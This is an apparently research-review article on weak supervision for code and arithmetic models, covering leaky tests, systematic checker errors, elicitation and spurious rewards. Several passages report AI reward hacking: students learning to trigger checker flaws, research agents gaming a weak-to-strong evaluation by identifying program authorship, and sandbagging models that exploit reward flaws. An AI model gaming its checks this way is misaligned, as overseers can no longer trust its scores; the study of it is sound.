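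The weaker the model, the more often its programs that passed the basic tests failed the thorough ones. The relationship was nearly linear across several model families. For some of the weaker models, programs that passed the basic tests were correct less often than a single unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, so no number of attempts would have let them match GPT-4o.

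Part of the reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose a share c of an author's programs are correct, all of these pass, and each wrong program passes with probability f. Then the share of buggy programs among those that pass is

(1 − c)f / (c + (1 − c)f)

Suppose f, the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, is 0.1. If a strong model writes correct programs 80% of the time, 2.4% of its programs that pass are wrong. For a weak model that is right 20% of the time, the figure is 29% with the same tests, because it submits more wrong programs for each correct one.

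Taking more samples on a given task doesn't change the share of passing programs that are buggy. Across a set of tasks, however, it can make the data worse by bringing in more of the hard tasks, where that share is higher. Suppose the weak author solves a hard task once in a thousand attempts, and 1% of its wrong programs pass the tests. About 91% of the passing programs are then buggy. With ten attempts, the task has roughly a 10% chance of entering the training data. With 200 attempts, the chance is 89%. Stroebl and colleagues found that the rate of false positives rose with the number of attempts, because the easy tasks were solved early and the hard ones remained. If a buggy program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computation was free.

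They suspected that weak models with imperfect tests would also produce poor training data, but they trained no students. The mathematics experiment by Bansal and colleagues is a reason to be cautious about that suspicion, because students trained on the smaller model's solutions did better even though those solutions contained faultier reasoning. The wider range of problems may help a student more than the hidden errors hurt it.

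The tests in the Princeton study were also written by people, and Stroebl and colleagues assumed that these tests never rejected a correct program. They left model-written tests as an open question, but expected such tests to widen the gap.

### Errors that a student can learn to trigger

Under execution filtering, the number of hidden bugs is fixed once the data is collected. In reinforcement learning it can grow, because the student keeps writing new programs and training favours whatever earns a reward. How much it grows depends on the kind of error.

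*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of random and systematic errors. Random errors occur at a constant rate throughout training, but the rate of systematic errors can change as the student's answers change.

Their experiments used arithmetic, not programming. The student had to add and subtract strings of decimal numbers, and the experimenters knew every right answer. This let them plant one kind of error at a time in an otherwise perfect checker. They trained two models for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and then measured the share of new problems that each solved in one attempt:

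| Error planted in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
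| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The random errors mostly delayed learning, and optimists answer the whole argument by saying that errors only cause delay. Egashira and colleagues accept this for random errors, though OLMo3-7B was still 13.5 points short in one condition when training stopped. Systematically rejecting correct answers in a particular format also only delayed learning, because the student could learn to avoid that format. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English, and the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. The student can adapt this way only if the checker accepts some form of correct answer, so it learns nothing about a topic on which every answer is rejected.

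A checker that systematically accepted near misses did lasting damage. The student soon produced almost nothing but answers the checker would accept. By about step 50, nearly every wrong answer earned the reward, so the attempts in a group no longer differed in reward and the student had nothing left to learn from. Its true score plateaued.

The words "Certainly" and "python" show how a plateau can differ from a collapse. A student could in principle add either word to an otherwise normal answer. It did roughly that with "Certainly", opening with the word and then doing the arithmetic properly. When the word was "python", it instead wrote something like a Python program and, since nothing ran the program, invented an output, usually with the wrong number.

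A hypothetical group of eight attempts shows how training reinforces this habit. Two attempts are written as Python and give wrong answers. The other six use ordinary arithmetic, and one of them is right. The checker rewards three attempts: the two in Python and the correct ordinary one. Each rewarded attempt gets an advantage of +1.29, and each of the other five gets −0.77. The Python style therefore averages +1.29, while ordinary arithmetic averages −0.43. Training moves the student towards the style that is always rewarded, and the student loses its ability to do arithmetic. This happens even though the checker never rejects a right answer, which means that J, the reward rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones, can't be negative. The noise theory predicts a collapse only when J is negative, because it assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be rewarded.

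Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between the two words with what they call conditional advantage. They take the answers that contain the trigger and average the advantages that a perfect checker would have given them. A positive value means that answers of this kind tend to be better than average. To test the idea, they trained a separate student for each of about sixty three-word phrases, with a checker that always accepted the phrase. Four of them illustrate the pattern:

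| Phrase that earns the reward | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Share correct after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

A common phrase that accompanies bad answers leads to collapse. For example, "Reason step by" came from the instructions, and the student ended up repeating the instructions instead of answering. If such a phrase is rare, it disappears, because good answers without it win more often at first. Phrases that accompany good answers spread with them and cause a plateau.

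The initial error rate is therefore a poor guide to how the student ends up. "To the result" and "reason step by" appeared about equally often before training, yet one student ended at 68% and the other at 2%. Another test halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted by keeping only those on one side of the right answer. The checker made fewer errors at the start, but the student ended up worse, probably because it learned to aim consistently too high or too low. The effect also depends on the student. A Qwen model already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so the same faulty checker did it no harm. Gupta and Joshi therefore call a systematic false positive exploitable only when the student can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

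Using a perfect checker once every ten steps largely fixed the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step.

It is unclear how much of this applies to programming. A planted word works on every problem, so the student needs to discover it only once, but a mistaken test about repeated values can be exploited on only one task or a few similar ones. To exploit such tests widely, the student would need a general habit that many of them reward, such as ignoring unusual inputs.

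A programming experiment found much less harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 MBPP tasks with two rewards, one from the original tests, about three per task, and the other from about a hundred extra tests per task. The original tests accept the same wrong programs every time, whereas Plesner and colleagues used noise that was redrawn. After 400 steps, the student trained with the extra tests led by only 0.20 percentage points on new tasks, and the data ruled out a lead of more than about 0.75 points.

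The wrong programs that earned rewards were mostly of kinds that the model already wrote before training, and their share of the rewards didn't grow. Zhang concludes that training with the weak tests left existing mistakes uncorrected but added no new ones. This supports the optimists' view, with some limits. Both students improved by less than 3 points, so there was little improvement for bad tests to reduce. The models were also small, and the training was short. Finally, people wrote the original tests, so the tests had gaps but not a weak model's misreadings.

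### Do a weak model's tests share its misunderstandings?

The dispute is now about whether a weak model's testing errors are independent, so that pooling can cancel them, or come from what the model misunderstands.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) states the pessimists' argument in general form. When a model misreads a specification and writes both the program and the tests from that reading, both fail from the same cause, which engineers call a common-mode failure. Having a second copy of the model write the tests may not be enough, since both copies have the same training.

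Tests that models write after seeing faulty code show signs of this. Konstantinou and colleagues found that models caught fewer faults when they wrote tests after writing the code than when they wrote them from the task description alone. Yet the tests written from the description alone often reached fewer faults, so the tests written after the code frequently ran the faulty behaviour but contained the wrong expected output. Writing more of them didn't help. With one prompting method that involved the code, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests and still caught fewer faults than it did with 4,374 tests written from the description.

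Hiding the code doesn't remove the problem. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four recent models wrote test suites for software projects from the specification alone:

| Test writer | Correct human programs that passed | Wrong programs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 55.9% | 87.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 49.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 16.5% |

Two of the four suites accepted wrong programs more often than correct ones. Used as a reward, they would push a student in the wrong direction. The comparison is rough, because the wrong programs came only from projects on which the model had failed (seven for Fable 5, twenty for GLM-5.2), but those are the projects on which a shared misunderstanding would show. A program also had to pass the whole suite to be accepted, so some of these models might do better with a looser threshold.

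Even tests with trusted expected outputs can overlap too much for pooling to work well. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, generated random inputs for competition problems and took the expected outputs from correct solutions. The share of wrong programs that they caught levelled off well before 100%. As an approximate explanation, they treat n tests with average correlation ρ as worth only n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. If a single test catches a bug with probability p, the detection rate then approaches

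1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ)

as n grows. For p = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, even an unlimited number of tests is worth only five independent ones and catches 83% of bugs. Ten fully independent tests would catch 97%. When models supplied the expected outputs too, Ma and colleagues found that many tests were invalid, and that the models' programs did much better on their own tests than on official ones.

However, a model's programs may pass most of its own tests because the tests are too easy, not because the programs and tests share a misunderstanding. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), an experiment in which a model revises its program and its tests together, most failures were programs that passed the model's own tests but failed hidden ones. The model may have misread the task, or understood it but left part of it untested. More varied tests would help catch what was left untested, but they wouldn't correct a misreading.

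Some evidence supports the optimists' reply that a stronger student's wrong programs need not resemble its supervisor's. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that particular models tend to make particular mistakes. On one problem, four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs that ran too slowly, and the strongest models never made this mistake. *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024) also suggests that incorrect code misleads a test writer less when the code is its own. If each model missed different faults, tests from several models should do clearly better than tests from one. Gureja and colleagues tried this with three test writers and got mixed results. The student gained 3 points in C++ and 1 in Java, but lost 1 in Python and 0.1 in JavaScript.

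*Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. Four models chose among prepared pieces of code to repair small programs that a new version of Python, Node.js or SQLite had broken. Each model also wrote test inputs from the release notes. The three weaker models' tests let through about a third of their own wrong repairs. Tests by the strongest model, GPT-5.6-luna, let through only 17%, 8% and 5% of the three models' wrong repairs.

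This looks like blindness to one's own mistakes, but the weaker models had also failed to write usable tests for many tasks. On the 21 tasks for which every model had tests, the share of wrong repairs that passed was as follows:

| Test writer | GPT-5.6-luna's repairs | Qwen3-8B's repairs | gpt-oss-20b's repairs | qwen3.6-35b's repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 0.0% | 15.7% | 12.5% | 2.1% |
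| Qwen3-8B | 40.0% | 14.3% | 17.9% | 10.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.0% | 25.7% | 26.8% | 2.1% |
| qwen3.6-35b | 40.0% | 15.7% | 21.4% | 23.4% |

On average, models missed 16.1% of their own wrong repairs and 18.7% of other models'. Chen, Zhu and colleagues therefore see no sign that models are worse at catching their own errors, and think the test writer's skill matters more.

That is only partly reassuring for weak supervision. The weaker models' tests missed 20% to 40% of the strongest model's wrong repairs, and two of the three test writers missed more of its errors than of their own. A strong student's mistakes may differ from its supervisor's but still pass the tests because they are subtler. When the models wrote whole programs instead of choosing pieces, one well-chosen extra input cut the share of wrong programs accepted from 52% to 11% for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 71% to 48% for GPT-5.6-luna.

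The table is based on only a few dozen wrong repairs per column, and the researchers chose the comparison after seeing the data. It also leaves out the mistake that worries pessimists most, a test with a wrong expected output. The expected outputs came from running the old program on the old version of the software, so a model that misread the task could choose an unhelpful input but couldn't supply a wrong answer.

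## The view that weak supervision draws out what the student already knows

Some researchers doubt that the student learns much programming from the weak supervisor's examples or tests. They disagree with both the optimists and the pessimists about testing, who assume that it does. A strong model has read a vast amount of code before fine-tuning, so it may already be able to write the program or recognise a correct one. If so, the supervisor only has to show which of its abilities the student should use, and labels full of mistakes may be enough for that. Researchers call this elicitation.

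Suppose a weak supervisor labels 1,000 programs as correct or incorrect and gets 700 of them right. The student can already recognise whether a program works and whether its layout is neat. If neatness matches only 550 of the labels, correctness fits them better. A student that learns to judge correctness will also get most of the other 300 programs right, and so outperform its supervisor. But if the supervisor was judging neatness, so that neatness matches 900 of the labels, the student will learn to judge neatness instead. Long training is a risk even in the first case, because a large model can eventually memorise the 300 wrong labels.

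### OpenAI's argument and experiments

Burns and colleagues made this argument in a study OpenAI first released in 2023. They gave the example that a model that can generate complicated code should also know whether the code follows the user's instructions. But they didn't train any model to write code. Their students answered 22 sets of classification questions about language, chose the best move in chess puzzles, or predicted which of several ChatGPT replies people would prefer.

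The students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but by very different margins. GPT-4 trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap on the language questions. On chess, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size. On ChatGPT preferences, it was about 0.1.

Burns and colleagues also changed the training objective to reinforce the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Reinforcing the student's own predictions would make little sense if the labels were its only source of knowledge.

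Other measurements support this view. Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they were copying some mistakes, but larger students copied fewer. The researchers also used true labels to fit a linear classifier to the student's internal activations. It was 72% accurate before the student was fine-tuned and 78% accurate after fine-tuning on weak labels, so training on faulty labels had made the right answers easier to read from the activations. Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels gave 82%.

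Burns and colleagues warn that their student models' pre-training data may have included similar tasks, which would make elicitation look easier than it is. This is a serious concern for programming because solutions to many standard problems are online.

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a version of the argument for a small two-layer neural network. Each input consists of d numbers, and the task depends on a single direction in that d-dimensional space. Pre-training has narrowed the student's search to a region with s dimensions, but the student doesn't yet know the direction. It can learn the direction from the weak model's outputs in about s^(3/2) steps, however large d is. The weak model needed about d^(p/2) × s^((p−2)/2) examples to learn the same task, where p measures how well hidden the direction is. For d = 10,000, s = 100 and p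 = 4, the student needs a thousand steps and the weak model needs ten billion examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

However, the theorem requires a fairly accurate supervisor, and it doesn't guarantee that the student will find the direction more precisely than the supervisor did. So it explains why weak supervision can work quickly, but not why a student would end up better than its supervisor.

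If elicitation accounts for most of the gains on code, the gains should depend more on the student than on the supervisor and shrink where the student lacks the skill. Elicitation would also make it less surprising that students in Gureja and colleagues' experiment learned nearly as much from programs that failed their tests as from programs that passed. In the optimists' theory, progress depends instead on J, the rate at which tests reward correct programs minus the rate at which they reward wrong ones.

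### Judging programs without running them

The coding part of Wen and colleagues' study comes closest to a test of elicitation on code, because the student had to say whether a program correctly solved a given problem, and neither model ran the program. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, which has half a billion parameters. The student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has four billion and hadn't yet been fine-tuned to follow instructions.

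The problems came from TACO, a collection of programming-competition problems. The training data and one test set used easy to medium problems, and a second test set used medium-hard to very hard ones. Wen and colleagues balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty. Otherwise, if 80% of the programs for hard problems were wrong, a model could score 80% on those problems by calling every program wrong.

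Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat-preference data:

- training the student on all of the weak labels
- training it only on labels about which the supervisor was confident
- starting from the student's own predictions, without a supervisor
- training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor judge

The researchers also tried a carefully written prompt with no training. Most of these baselines reached a PGR of only about 0.2 across the study's chat, mathematics and coding tasks.

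Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then developed new methods on the chat data, and the researchers applied two of these to mathematics and code, adjusting only the settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, the best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The code score was still double the human-tuned baseline. The runner-up reached 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code.

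Wen and colleagues describe several methods that the agents found, but they don't name the two methods in their discussion of this transfer. The highest-scoring method they describe, with a PGR of 0.93 on chat preferences, uses only one bit of information from the weak labels. It presents each pair of replies to the student in both orders and searches the student's activations for a direction that separates better replies from worse ones. Because this search uses no labels, it doesn't determine which end of the direction means "better", so the method uses a majority vote of the weak labels to decide.

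The method then fine-tunes the student on the weak labels, giving little weight to those that contradict the direction. Finally, again without labels, it makes small random changes to the student's parameters and moves towards those that make its answers more confident and more consistent when the replies swap places.

Another method, with a PGR of 0.78 on chat, fits the description of the runner-up, which relied heavily on the student's predictions before any training. It treats those predictions as a prior probability and the supervisor's label as unreliable evidence. Applied to code, it would work as follows. Suppose the supervisor calls 70% of correct programs correct and also 40% of wrong ones. If the student's prior probability that a program is correct is q and the supervisor calls it incorrect, Bayes' rule gives

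probability that the program is correct = 0.3q / (0.3q + 0.6(1 − q))

For q = 0.6 this is 0.43, so the revised answer follows the supervisor's label, but for q = 0.95 it is 0.90, so the revised answer follows the student's own prediction. The method trains the student on these revised probabilities, uses the trained student to re-estimate how reliable the supervisor is, and repeats.

This works well when the student's initial judgments are good. Wen and colleagues report that these judgments were much weaker on code than on mathematics. If the program in the example is wrong, a student with q = 0.95 replaces a correct label with a wrong one, and later rounds may reinforce the mistake. Uncertainty alone would do little harm, because at q = 0.5 the revised probability still follows the label. So the student was probably wrong with some confidence on many programs.

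This failure is the clearest sign in the study that elicitation works only if the student already has the skill. A trial on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, had a similar outcome. One of the agents' best methods improved the model's predictions of chat preferences by half a percentage point, which is within the margin of error. Wen and colleagues attribute this result to the weak preferences they extracted from the untrained model, and suspect that better questioning would have found stronger ones.

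The 0.47 is encouraging for a method not designed for code, but the student only learned to judge programs. The study didn't test whether a student trained this way would also write better programs.

### How the agents got round the supervisor

The agents also found ways to score well on code without using the supervisor's labels or what the student already knew. Wen and colleagues had collected programs from several language models so that no single model's style would reveal which programs were correct. The agents learned to group the programs by the model that wrote them, then worked out which groups contained more correct ones.

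Such a shortcut can produce a high PGR. Suppose half of the programs come from a model that is right 80% of the time and half from one that is right 20% of the time. Half of all the programs are then correct, but a student that labels every program from the better model correct and every other program incorrect is 80% accurate. If the supervisor scores 55% and the ceiling is 75%, the student's PGR is 1.25, even though it never checked whether the code works.

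Agents also wrote unit tests and ran the programs against them. Although this is good practice in ordinary software development, Anthropic disqualified these entries because the experiment was meant to find out what weak labels could draw out of the student.

Testing on harder problems doesn't reveal such shortcuts. Wen and colleagues found that methods exploiting patterns in the mathematics and coding data also did well on the harder test sets, presumably because the patterns persisted there. So they let the agents develop methods only on chat preferences and kept code for the final check. A high PGR on code is therefore weak evidence of elicitation unless the experimenters can rule out authorship, style and the ability to run the programs as explanations.

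### Rewards that carry no information

If supervision only has to activate a skill, even a meaningless reward might do it. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and a series of increasingly bad rewards. It began at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and improved as follows:

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
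|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The coin toss gave nearly three quarters of the gain from correct rewards, although it has a J of zero. Shao and colleagues traced much of the improvement to the model's habit of writing answers partly as Python programs, although it couldn't run them and had to make up their output. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers. These were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. All four rewards that didn't require the correct answer made the habit more common, and with the coin toss it eventually appeared in 95.6% of answers. With correct rewards it spread at first, then declined as the model got better at reasoning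 in ordinary language. Simply making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points.

The habit was specific to that family of models. The same opening sentence lowered one Llama model's score from 36.8% to 8.2%, and random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. Rewarding the word "python" improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, a checker that accepted any answer containing "python" nearly destroyed two other models' ability. Their idea of conditional advantage fits both results, because writing Python was associated with better answers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and worse ones in the other two models.

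Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards can favour some habits over others because of clipping, a rule that stops GRPO from changing a token's probability too much at once. With typical limits of 0.8 and 1.2 times the old value, a token with probability 0.05 can't rise above 0.06, while a token with probability 0.9 can never reach its upper limit of 1.08. Random rewards push probabilities up as often as down, but clipping blocks more of the upward pushes on rare tokens, so common habits become more common. When the researchers removed clipping, scores rose or fell by chance.

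There are at least two rival explanations for the gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes them to contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi recount that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each problem's text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On uncontaminated problems, only correct rewards brought stable gains. Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that random rewards can also help without contamination, because a strong model produces few wrong answers for them to reinforce. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, since the experiments differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

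None of these explanations requires the model to have learned any mathematics from the random rewards. Shao and colleagues say that such gains don't reflect an improvement in capability, and they recommend random rewards as a control. The same control would be useful for weak tests. If a student gains as much from random rewards as from a weak supervisor's tests, the gain can't be attributed to the tests.

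### Random rewards on code

On Python problems, Rad and colleagues' condition with J = 0 was in effect a coin toss, and it barely improved their student. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, ran a fuller test with OLMo-2, whose developers have published copies of the model from many stages of its training. These include pre-training on mostly web text and then "mid-training" on selected, more task-focused material. Mao and colleagues took several copies and trained each one separately on MBPP for 500 steps. One reward required a program to pass all of the trusted tests, and the other was a coin toss. Each prompt also showed the model one of the tests. The figures are percentages of 200 new problems solved:

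| Copy of OLMo-2 | Before | Trusted tests, average | Coin toss, average | Coin toss, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pre-training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| After 5 billion tokens of mid-training | 7.0 | 21.3 | 4.8 | 19.0 |
| After 13 billion | 0.0 | 20.6 | 2.4 | 14.5 |
| After 26 billion | 0.0 | 22.9 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| After 50 billion | 0.0 | 23.4 | 2.4 | 19.0 |

The first row is based on one run with trusted tests and two with a coin toss, and each other row is based on four and eight, respectively. Two of the copies that started at zero reached 14.5% and 19% without any feedback on correctness, so they must already have had some skill to draw out. A score of exactly zero may partly reflect answers in an unusable form. But after mid-training, only 3 of the 32 coin-toss runs ended above 10% and 27 ended at 2.5% or below, while all 16 runs with trusted tests reached at least 16.5%.

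The table supports half of the elicitation view. The student's state largely determined whether training worked at all, since even perfect feedback didn't help a student at the end of pre-training. Once the student was ready, the results depended mostly on the quality of the reward. The comparison is slightly confounded because the coin-toss runs also had a small extra term in their training objective.

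Mao and colleagues separated the effect of the student from that of its supervision more strictly in a related experiment, though on arithmetic rather than code. Two copies of OLMo-2, one from the end of pre-training and one from early mid-training, learned from identical stored answers with identical random rewards. When the answers came from the earlier copy, that copy gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When the answers came from the later copy, the earlier copy gained 2.9 points and the later one gained 13.7. Both copies received the same supervision in each comparison, so the difference between them must come from the student. But both gained more from the later copy's answers, so the source of the training material also mattered.

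The researchers also replaced the arithmetic questions with strings of random tokens. When an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the random tokens, 4 of 32 runs gained more than 10 points, and one rose from about 20% to 68.5%. No run gained more than 10 points without the instruction. Training with the instruction conveyed almost nothing except which task was meant. It did not reliably improve the model, since the average score fell slightly.

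Rewarding a program's format also seems to have limited benefits. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) used diffusion models, which refine a whole program in stages instead of writing it from left to right. Rewarding the right format improved their scores on HumanEval but not on the harder problems of LiveCodeBench. This is what we would expect if the reward drew out a skill that was enough only for the easier problems.

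In all of these experiments, the researchers had to infer what the student could already do. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) instead used students whose ability was known, because researchers had deliberately trained them to hide it, including on competitive programming. Imitating a weaker model's solutions broke the habit of underperforming, and reinforcement learning could then restore full performance. Imitation alone did not restore full performance when the supervisor was much weaker than the student. Reinforcement learning alone almost always taught the student to exploit flaws in the reward, even though the student could already solve the problems honestly.

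## Do students trained on a weaker model's programs surpass it?

A student trained on a weaker model's programs usually outscores that model, but it often did so before training too. More useful questions are how much the student improves on its own starting score, and whether it has become better at programming or only at presenting its answers. Much of the evidence comes from 2023 and 2024 models, which are small and weak by today's standards.

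### Gains that come from the form of the answer

*Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) used a small model's programs to help train larger ones at Meta. Llama 2 70B, a general-purpose model about as good at Python as the small code model, wrote 62,000 interview-style questions, of which about 52,000 remained after duplicates were removed. The small model, Code Llama 7B, then wrote unit tests and ten solutions for each question. The researchers ran the solutions and kept the first one that passed the tests. This produced about 14,000 examples, so nearly three questions in four yielded no example. The researchers preferred the 7B model because using it was more efficient than generating fewer solutions with the 34B model for the same amount of computation.

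To measure the effect, they trained students on general instruction data with and without these examples, then tested them on MBPP. Some prompts began with three worked examples and others had none. The figures are percentages of problems solved:

| Student | Worked examples in the prompt | Without the 7B model's programs | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | three | 43.4 | 44.4 |
| 7B | none | 37.6 | 37.4 |
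| 13B | three | 46.2 | 49.4 |
| 13B | none | 20.4 | 40.2 |

The 13B student's score without worked examples nearly doubled, largely because it learned to format its answers correctly. The prompt told the model to put its program between two tags so that software could find it. According to Rozière and colleagues, students trained on the 7B model's programs learned this format easily, while the others sometimes failed to follow it. The 13B student could already write many of the programs, since it solved 46.2% of the problems when given worked examples. Without the examples, it scored far below the 7B student, which would make no sense if the scores measured only programming ability.

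By a rough calculation, better programming accounts for only 1.4 points of the 19.8-point gain in the 13B student's score with no worked examples. Without the 7B model's programs, that score was 44% of the student's score with three examples. If that proportion had stayed the same while the score with three examples rose to 49.4%, the score with none would have risen only to 21.8%.

The gain from 46.2% to 49.4% is better evidence, though it is small. Code Llama 7B, which wrote the training programs, solved 41.4% of the problems with three worked examples. The 13B student scored 8 points higher than that, but it would have scored nearly 5 points higher even without the 7B model's programs.

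The 34B student was further ahead of the 7B model that wrote the programs, and its results were mixed. After instruction training, it solved 57.0% of MBPP, up from 55.0%, but 41.5% of HumanEval, down from 48.8%. The training also included general chat and safety data, so the drop may be unrelated to the 7B model's programs.

### One student, five authors

*SelfCodeAlign* (Wei, Cassano et al., 2024) gives the most informative comparison, because it trained the same student on programs from each of several weaker models in turn. Each weaker model started from the same 37,000 Python functions taken from public code. It listed the programming concepts in a function, created a new task that used them, and wrote several programs for the task, each with its own tests. The pipeline then ran the programs against their tests and kept one passing program per task.

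The student was CodeQwen1.5-7B, which had the highest score of the five models before fine-tuning. The test was HumanEval+, the version of HumanEval with extra tests. The figures are percentages of problems solved:

| Author of the data | Author before fine-tuning | Author after training on its own data | CodeQwen1.5-7B after training on that author's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4 | 35.4 | 48.8 |
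| Llama-3-8B | 29.3 | 42.7 | 54.9 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 37.8 | 55.5 | 56.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 44.5 | 65.9 | 59.1 |
| CodeQwen1.5-7B | 45.7 | 65.2 | 65.2 |

The student scored 45.7% before training and improved with every model's data. It beat three of the four other models that supplied data, even after those models had trained on their own programs, though it led StarCoder2-15B by only one problem. The fourth, DeepSeek-Coder-33B, was weaker than the student before fine-tuning but slightly stronger afterwards, and the student finished well behind it.

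Wei and colleagues don't report a PGR, and they had no student trained with trusted supervision to set a ceiling. If the 65.2% that CodeQwen reached on its own data stands in for the ceiling, their scores imply:

PGR with StarCoder2-3B = (48.8 − 35.4) / (65.2 − 35.4) = 0.45

PGR with Llama-3-8B = (54.9 − 42.7) / (65.2 − 42.7) = 0.54

These PGR values are similar, but training on Llama-3-8B's data improved the student more than training on StarCoder2-3B's data did. Before any training, the same formula gives CodeQwen a PGR of 0.35 against StarCoder2-3B and 0.13 against Llama-3-8B. StarCoder2-3B's data raised the student's score by 3.1 points, or five problems, which could easily be chance. Llama-3-8B's data raised it by 9.2 points, or fifteen problems, which is harder to attribute to chance.

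The PGR also depends on which score represents the author. Using the authors' scores from before fine-tuning would give values of 0.57 and 0.71, but it would mean comparing a student that had learned to follow instructions with an author that hadn't.

The rows of the table differ in their tasks as well as their programs, because each author wrote both. Some of the weaker authors' tasks were poor. One of StarCoder2-3B's, for example, was to write a function that replaces the strings in a list with the corresponding strings in the same list. The student may therefore have learned less from weak authors because their tasks were worse, even where their solutions were fine.

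The training conditions also differed. StarCoder2-3B and Llama-3-8B produced 12,000 and 11,000 examples, compared with CodeQwen's 16,000, and the researchers doubled the learning rate when training on other models' data. The number of examples probably mattered little, since in a separate test CodeQwen scored the same with 15,600 unfiltered examples as with 27,700.

A more serious limitation is that the study compared data from different models only on HumanEval+, where fine-tuning produced unusually large gains. In the study's main run, CodeQwen trained on 74,000 of its own examples. Its score rose by 21.4 points on HumanEval+, but only 5 on MBPP+ and 1.6 on LiveCodeBench, a set of 400 recent competition problems. Much of the gain on HumanEval+ may therefore come from learning how to respond to that kind of request, as with Code Llama. Data from the weaker models might have improved CodeQwen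 very little on competition problems.

### How much the programs' correctness matters

Wei and colleagues also varied which of CodeQwen's own programs it learned from, using the tests it had written to sort them:

| Programs in the training data | Number | Share that passed their tests | Score on HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing only | 15,600 | 100% | 65.2 |
| Random | 15,600 | 24.2% | 61.6 |
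| Random | 27,700 | 24.1% | 61.6 |
| Failing only | 15,600 | 0% | 57.9 |

One reason for optimism is that the scores follow the pass rate. Choosing programs by running a model's own unreliable tests, without any trusted ones, raised the score by 3.6 points over choosing at random, or six problems out of 164.

Pessimists object that CodeQwen wrote both the programs and the tests. Some programs that failed were therefore probably correct, and some that passed were probably wrong. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the generated tests may contain errors. Filtering also cut the data from 27,700 tasks to 15,600, presumably because the other tasks had no passing program. The dropped tasks were probably among the harder ones, which were especially valuable in Gureja and colleagues' experiment.

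The elicitation view fits the last row best. Training only on failing programs raised the student's score from 45.7% to 57.9%, 63% of the gain from training on passing programs. If most of the failing programs really were wrong, they can't have taught the student much about correct solutions, but they could still have taught it to read an instruction and answer with a complete program.

Across the two tables, CodeQwen scored higher after training on its own failing programs (57.9%) than after training on passing programs by StarCoder2-3B, Llama-3-8B or StarCoder2-15B. Its lead over training on StarCoder2-15B's programs was only three problems, but neither the optimists nor the pessimists would have predicted any lead, because both expect the programs' correctness, or at least the tests' verdicts, to matter more than which model wrote them.

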